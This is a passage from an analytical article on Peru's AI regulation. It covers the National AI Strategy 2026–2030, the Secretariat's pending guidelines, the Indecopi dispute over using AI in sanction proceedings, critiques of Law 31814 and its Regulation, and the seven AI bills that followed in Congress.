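| National AI Strategy | September 2026 | Approved in April 2026 |
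| Ethical guidelines | About June 2026 | Approval unconfirmed |
| Algorithmic transparency guidelines | No date | Approval unconfirmed |
| Yearly reports to Congress | End of each March | Delivery unconfirmed |

The Secretariat oversees how public bodies carry out the National AI Strategy 2026–2030, which the PCM approved through Ministerial Resolution 152-2026-PCM. *Toward a Smart State*, an article from CIAT, an international body of tax administrations, dates the resolution to 29 April. The official gazette published it on 1 May. The strategy applies to all public bodies, while firms, universities and citizens may use it as a reference, according to *Peru* (2026) from the state news agency Andina.

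Each public body must write an AI action plan covering at least three years, with objectives, indicators, priority projects and an assessment of its starting point. It must first appoint an AI officer to coordinate the work and look after ethical and quality standards. The resolution also creates the AI Peru Catalogue, a platform where the state will share data, models and tools.

These duties are more concrete than anything in article 4. However, the PCM had ninety working days, until about mid-September, to define the AI officer's profile and functions, so a body that moved quickly would have had to fill the post before knowing what the job required. Public bodies also carry out the strategy according to their budgets and capacities, which gives poorer ones an excuse to do little.

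The data strategy concerns one of the six tasks in article 4, making good public data available. Resolution 049-2026-PCM approved the strategy, according to the Peruvian government's presentation *Del dato abierto a la evidencia, la innovación y la inteligencia artificial*. The task is far from finished. Hiperderecho's *IA en el Peru Reglamento listo datos pendientes* (2025), whose title translates as "regulation ready, data pending", came out soon after the Regulation. The strategy was approved a few months later, but approval alone does not supply the missing data.

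The ethical guidelines were due within 180 working days of the Regulation's publication. Gobierno del Perú's *Estándares Éticos de la IA para el Gobierno Digital de Perú* (2024) covers principles such as human dignity, fairness, transparency and robustness, and could serve as a starting point. It does not meet the requirement, because it predates the Regulation by nine months and concerns digital government, whereas the new guidelines must also cover private developers and users.

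Some evidence suggests that the Secretariat missed the deadline. Andina's *Peru* reported that officials presented ethical guidelines and standards as part of one of the strategy's four pillars at its launch in early May, which implies that there was still work to do. On 30 July, about two months after the guidelines were due, the tax agency adopted its own AI policy. The resolution, SUNAT (2026), cites the law and several articles of the Regulation but no ethical guidelines. This is weak evidence, since an agency need not cite every document it has used. The resolution does show that at least one large public body was complying with the Regulation before its September deadline.

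The transparency guidelines have no deadline, although medium-sized and large firms in health, finance and the other sectors covered first had to start informing users on 10 September 2026. If the guidelines were not ready by then, each firm had to decide for itself what counts as a clear notice or an adequate explanation.

The Secretariat's powers could still change. In September 2026 Montezuma reported that the executive had asked Congress for power to legislate on subjects including cybersecurity and digital governance. Congress can grant such power for a limited time, and the resulting decrees rank as laws, so they could let the Secretariat impose fines, which the Regulation could not. It isn't clear whether Congress granted the request or whether the government planned to change the Secretariat at all.

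### The Indecopi dispute

In July 2026 a disagreement over Indecopi's use of AI tested how far the AI rules settle disputes within the state. Indecopi, which can fine businesses, had been using AI in some investigations. In *Uso de IA en procesos sancionadores*, published in *Gestión*, Rosales Diaz (2026) wrote that a PCM report had reopened the debate over AI in proceedings that can end in a penalty. Specialists disagreed on whether existing law allowed Indecopi to use AI.

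Osterling's *Boletin Defensa del Consumidor Febrero 2026* (2026) described Indecopi's planned inspection programme of more than 1,700 actions for the year, with AI tools to support inspections and online monitoring, especially of e-commerce.

The objection rests on the right to due process and the principle of legality, under which a public body may do only what the law empowers it to do. Law 31814 declares it a national interest to use AI to improve public services, but such a declaration does not authorise an agency to punish people with AI's help. Against the objection, the Regulation is plainly written on the assumption that public bodies will use AI, and its list of prohibited uses does not include sanction proceedings.

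If the software searches online shops for suspicious advertisements and an official checks each one, it resembles any other search tool, and Indecopi's existing power to investigate probably covers it. The objection is much stronger if the software decides that a company broke the law or sets the fine. The company needs to know the reasons for a penalty to contest it, and an official who merely signs the result has not really exercised the power the law gave to Indecopi.

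The legal weight of the PCM report depends on which PCM office wrote it, which is unclear. *Gestión*'s summary attributes it only to the PCM and does not describe it as binding. Several PCM offices give opinions, including the legal office that Peñares Flores heads, but the Regulation gives the power to issue binding opinions on AI rules to the PCM acting through the Secretariat. A report from another PCM office might persuade Indecopi but would not bind it under that provision.

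Even a binding opinion from the Secretariat might not end the dispute, because such opinions can only interpret AI rules, and the limits on Indecopi's power to punish come mainly from administrative law and the Constitution. The Regulation was also less relevant to the dispute because its specific duties for public bodies, including human oversight of high-risk systems, did not become compulsory for the executive until September 2026, two months after the dispute became news.

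Indecopi is also one of the agencies that take complaints about AI. When Indecopi itself uses an AI system, the Secretariat can ask questions, recommend changes and report officials to the Comptroller General, but it cannot cancel a fine. A company that thinks Indecopi left the decision in its case to an AI system would have to appeal the penalty and then challenge it in court.

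## How Peru's early law was received

Peru was the first country in Latin America to pass a national law devoted to AI, but it did not set general duties for developers and users until it issued the 2025 Regulation. Early supporters praised the law's aims and timing. Later critics wrote mostly about the Regulation, and members of Congress introduced at least seven more bills on AI.

### Whether Peru was first

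The Rio Times, a news site, reported that Peru was the first country in Latin America and the Caribbean to legislate on AI. The consultancy Access Partnership's 2023 *Access Alert* more cautiously called Peru "one of the leading countries" in the region. *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial en el Perú* (2026) is a report from CELE, a centre for freedom of expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina. Its introduction calls Peru "the first country" with a specific AI framework, but its conclusions call it only "one of the first".

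Whether the claim holds depends on what counts as legislating on AI.

| Meaning of "first" | Peru | Brazil | El Salvador | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National law devoted to AI | Law 31814, July 2023 | No law by June 2026 | AI promotion law, February 2025 | Yes |
| General duties for developers and users | 2025 Regulation, from January 2026 | Bill pending in June 2026 | No implementing rules by June 2026 | Only for the Regulation |
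| Comprehensive rules based on risk | 2025 Regulation | Bill pending in June 2026 | None | Only for the Regulation |

The best evidence on national laws is *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025), from the consultancy Niubox. It counts 193 AI bills in 13 countries between January 2021 and September 2025. It names five laws in force, although its statistics give nine. One of the five is from El Salvador and the other four are from Peru: Law 31814, a 2024 law on AI in consulates, a 2025 law that increases penalties for crimes committed with AI, and the 2020 decree on digital trust. The decree predates Law 31814 but covers AI only in passing.

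Brazil's main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. CELE reported in June 2026 that Brazil still had no AI law in force. Medina Hermosilla's bill on the scope of Law 31814 states that Brazil approved its AI framework in 2024, which apparently confuses the Senate's vote with final approval.

Law 31814 placed almost no duties on developers and users, so it was not the first law to bind them. El Salvador's law is also a weak candidate, because it promotes AI, offers safeguards to developers and researchers, and creates a national agency meant to build alliances with companies rather than control them. Peru's Regulation can therefore reasonably be called the first in the region to impose general duties, though narrower duties are older. Brazil's data protection law, for example, already let people request a review of fully automated decisions.

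In *IA en el Perú*, a September 2025 Hiperderecho report, León Pacheco described the Regulation, rather than the law, as Latin America's first comprehensive and general regulation of AI. For readers interested in enforceable rules, this is the most defensible version of the claim that Peru was first. Chile could still be first with a comprehensive regime that has its own fines. In August 2025, its lower house approved a risk-based bill in general terms. The bill sets fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or more than 1.3 billion pesos.

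### Influence on other countries

Access Partnership expected Peru's law to send "a positive message" to legislators in Colombia, Mexico and Brazil. There is no clear evidence that any country copied the law or deliberately avoided its approach.

Fernández de Córdova and colleagues found that many of the region's 37 bills for a general AI framework draw directly on the European Union's AI Act. Peru's own Regulation also follows the EU's risk-based approach, though its drafters looked at Korea, China and Canada too. If another country passes similar rules, the most likely explanation is that both countries borrowed from Europe.

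Peru's law is also in the minority because it promotes AI. By the same count, 59% of the bills mainly restrict AI, 26% mainly promote it, and the rest do both. El Salvador also chose promotion, but as part of a wider effort to attract technology companies, so its choice can be explained without Peru's influence. CELE suggests that legislators elsewhere could use Peru's framework as a starting point and its weaker parts as a warning, but this does not show that any have done so.

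### Early praise and doubts

The Lima Chamber of Commerce welcomed the law in its magazine, La Cámara, in July 2023. *Ley de IA será un pilar para mejora de servicios públicos* called it a historic milestone and an ethical framework that put citizens at the centre of digital transformation. It also raised doubts about whether citizens and institutions could adapt quickly enough, whether personal data would be safe, and whether everyone affected would have a fair say in AI policy. It warned that the Secretariat would need money and experts in both AI and regulation. The Regulation later gave the Secretariat more work but no new funding.

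Access Partnership argued that the law gave industry and users certainty, and that further rules might in time increase investment in cloud services and data centres. The argument is only partly convincing, because companies learned that Peru wanted more AI and which office would be in charge, but not what rules they would have to follow. Access Partnership also warned governments against imprecise rules, and several of the law's principles are imprecise.

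Marushka Chocobar, who led the Secretariat when Congress passed the law, supported it but called its implementation a significant challenge because AI affects so many fields. The Rio Times reported her view in an undated article, which also said that working groups were already forming. The article gave 8 November as the date the law would take effect, but the law had been in force since July 2023. The November date was probably the executive's deadline for the detailed rules.

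### Leaving the rules to a decree

A common criticism of Law 31814 is that Congress approved general principles and left the substantive rules to the executive. CELE focused its analysis on the Regulation because it found the most important and detailed content there. As a result of this approach, Congress never voted on which uses of AI to ban or which crimes would justify real-time face recognition in public.

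In a 2024 letter to Congress, *Carta N° 68-2024/DE/COMEXPERU*, ComexPerú argued that any further rules should go into the Regulation, because separate laws would scatter the rules and make them harder to apply. The Regulation is a decree, so the executive can also amend it without a vote in Congress, which helps when technology changes quickly. But the first version took more than two years, and a decree cannot create fines. A decree is a reasonable place for technical duties such as record-keeping, but a poor one for limits on police powers, which affect basic rights and deserve a public debate in Congress.

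CELE also objects to several of the Regulation's rules:

- **Manipulation.** The Regulation bans AI that manipulates people but does not clearly separate manipulation from persuasion. CELE fears that a broad reading could cover news recommendations or targeted political advertising, and discourage lawful speech. It concedes that the EU's AI Act has a similar problem, though the European text is more specific. The Secretariat could narrow the ban through a binding opinion, and its inability to fine anyone should reduce the effect on speech.
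- **Mass surveillance.** CELE concludes that the Regulation legitimises mass surveillance that has a legal basis. This overstates the problem, because the Regulation also bans surveillance that affects fundamental rights disproportionately. CELE is right, however, that the Regulation does not require a judge's approval or regular reviews. Since a decree ranks below a law, it would also offer little protection against surveillance that Congress had authorised.
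- **Face recognition.** Peru and the EU both restrict real-time biometric identification in public. The EU allows it for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life, or locating suspects in serious crimes. Peru allows it in preliminary investigations of many crimes. CELE worries that police could use it at a protest if some of the participants were under investigation. The EU's list of crimes is long too, so the more serious difference is that Peru's Regulation does not require a judge's approval beforehand.
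- **Transparency.** CELE argues that transparency duties fall mainly on companies and that the state has no equivalent ones. This seems to be a mistake. The Regulation's timetable, which CONCYTEC's lawyers quoted in a report reproduced by Peñares Flores, applies the transparency article to public bodies as well.

CELE adds that the Peruvian rules never mention freedom of expression, while the EU's AI Act does. Peru's constitutional protections still apply, but an explicit reference would give officials a reason to consider free speech when they interpret the vaguer bans.

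### Rules without data

León Pacheco made the more practical criticism that Peru had won the regional "race" to regulate AI but lacked the data to put the rules into practice. The Regulation assumes that public bodies can build and run AI systems, which need reliable data.

Her evidence comes largely from the government. A draft of the national data strategy rated the state's data management at an average of 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 11% of ministries had a data governance officer. By July 2025, 96 of 378 public bodies had not opened an account on the national open-data platform, and the PCM, which is in charge of the policy, had published no datasets there.

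One reply to León Pacheco is that much of the Regulation does not depend on public data. Its bans apply to everyone, and a private bank can assess borrowers from its own records. The state also needs rules now because it already uses AI, and poor data makes biased results more likely. León Pacheco's argument is therefore a weak reason to delay regulation, though it does give strong grounds for doubting that AI will improve public services, which is the law's main promise.

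### Promotion against control

In *La regulación de la inteligencia artificial dentro del marco del derecho digital*, a 2025 thesis at the Catholic University of Peru, Paredes Medina calls the country's approach "normative schizophrenia". In his account, the executive promotes AI through Law 31814 and the Regulation, while Congress tries to control it through restrictive bills and heavier criminal penalties. He argues that this inconsistency confuses companies and discourages investment.

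The division is less clear than he suggests. A member of Congress wrote the bill that became Law 31814, and Congress passed it with no votes against. Promotion and punishment are also compatible, since a state can encourage hospitals to use AI and still impose heavier penalties on people who use it for fraud. The inconsistency is more serious where proposals would regulate the same companies differently, for example by requiring the state to certify a system that the Regulation lets the developer classify.

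Paredes Medina proposes "responsive regulation", a theory by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. Under this approach, the regulator begins with advice and persuasion, then gives companies a chance to correct mistakes, and reserves severe penalties for those that refuse to comply. He argues this would suit a state with limited resources because it would save enforcement for the worst cases.

The Secretariat has no severe penalties to keep in reserve, which is a problem for Paredes Medina's model. He recognises that leniency can look like impunity without a credible threat, and he relies on agencies such as Indecopi and the data protection authority to provide that threat. Because those agencies cannot enforce the AI rules as such, his model would need a new law from Congress.

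### The bills that followed

Less than five months after the law's publication, Congress received a new AI bill, *Proyecto de Ley que precisa la formalización digital en sistemas y aplicaciones* (Medina Minaya, 2023), which proposed rules on the "digital formalisation" of systems that use AI. Several later bills went much further.

In February, Bill 7033/2023-CR, *Ley que regula el desarrollo y uso de la inteligencia artificial* (Zeballos Madariaga, 2024), proposed regulating the development and use of artificial intelligence. According to ComexPerú's letter, developers would have had to register their systems, get them certified before launch, give the authorities access to source code and take responsibility for harm. The bill would also have required liability insurance. The Secretariat could have inspected systems and banned those that broke the law.

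ComexPerú replied that these duties would slow innovation, expose trade secrets and favour large companies that could afford to comply. It wanted the state to regulate people's conduct rather than the technology. ComexPerú was right that certifying every system would be excessive, since a spelling checker does not need the same scrutiny as a diagnostic tool. Its claim that certification might violate net neutrality is weaker, because that principle mainly concerns how internet providers treat traffic.

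By mid-2024 the Science Committee, which Zeballos had chaired that April, was working on a 14-article draft. Accinelli Obando (2024), in *Informe N° D000336-2024-CONCYTEC-DPP-SDITT*, judged it redundant and not viable. CONCYTEC's legal office added that the draft did not specify whether it would amend or repeal Law 31814. Redundancy was a fair criticism of the definitions but not of the bans, because Law 31814 contained no bans and the Regulation was still a draft. The committee's text banned predictive policing based only on a person's profile, as the Regulation later did. It also banned emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet. In 2026, CELE listed both practices as banned in the EU but not in Peru.

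In June 2024, Cruz Mamani introduced another bill, the *Proyecto Ley de Fomento y Regulación del Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial*, to both promote and regulate AI.

In November 2025, Reymundo Mercado argued that Law 31814 fell short because it had no principle of traceability, the ability to trace AI products to their origin. His main concern was deepfakes, and he cited labelling rules in the EU and China. His bill would add a principle stating that tracing is possible and insert the word "traceable" into two of the Secretariat's tasks, but it would not require labelling.

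**Scope and liability.** In support of her bill of the same month, Medina Hermosilla blamed Peru's 63rd place in a 2024 AI readiness index on the lack of a clear legal framework. The ranking is poor evidence for this, because Chile, Brazil and Mexico all ranked higher without an AI law in force. Her case for adding remedies to the law is stronger, since it has none.

In December 2025, Ugarte Mamani proposed Bill 13553/2025-CR, *Ley que modifica el artículo 4 de la Ley 31814*, which would have the Secretariat promote a "progressive, rights-protecting and collaborative" AI ecosystem. The Secretariat's staff called the change merely declarative because it created no duties and addressed no specific problem. The PCM's legal office agreed in February 2026 that the bill was not viable. CONCYTEC's lawyers found it viable but observed that two of the adjectives repeated existing text, though "progressive"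 might add flexibility. A later CONCYTEC letter in the Congreso de la República's files also gave a favourable technical opinion. The PCM had the better argument, although the same criticism applies to much of the current article 4.

Bill 14544/2025-CR, Jiménez Heredia's bill on remedies and audits, would do more to change the law. It reached the Science Committee, the second committee to consider it, on 7 May 2026, according to the Congreso de la República's *Informe de admisibilidad N°20-CCIT-2025-2026* (2026).

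| Bill | Main proposal | Last confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| 6524/2023-CR, Medina Minaya | "Digital formalisation" of AI systems | Introduced, November 2023 |
| 7033/2023-CR, Zeballos Madariaga | Registration, certification and liability | Committee draft, mid-2024 |
| 8223/2023-CR, Cruz Mamani | Promotion and regulation of AI | Introduced, June 2024 |
| Traceability, Reymundo Mercado | New principle of traceability | Introduced, November 2025 |
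| Scope and liability, Medina Hermosilla | Coverage of private firms, register and liability | Introduced, November 2025 |
| 13553/2025-CR, Ugarte Mamani | New wording for one of the Secretariat's tasks | In committee, early 2026 |
| 14544/2025-CR, Jiménez Heredia | Binding duties, audits and remedies | In committee, May 2026 |

None of these seven bills appears to have become law before a new Congress took office in July 2026. After earlier elections, pending bills generally lapsed unless a party in the new Congress asked to revive them. It isn't clear whether any party has done so for these. Bill 14544 would make the most practical difference if revived, because it would let authorities penalise breaches of the AI rules.
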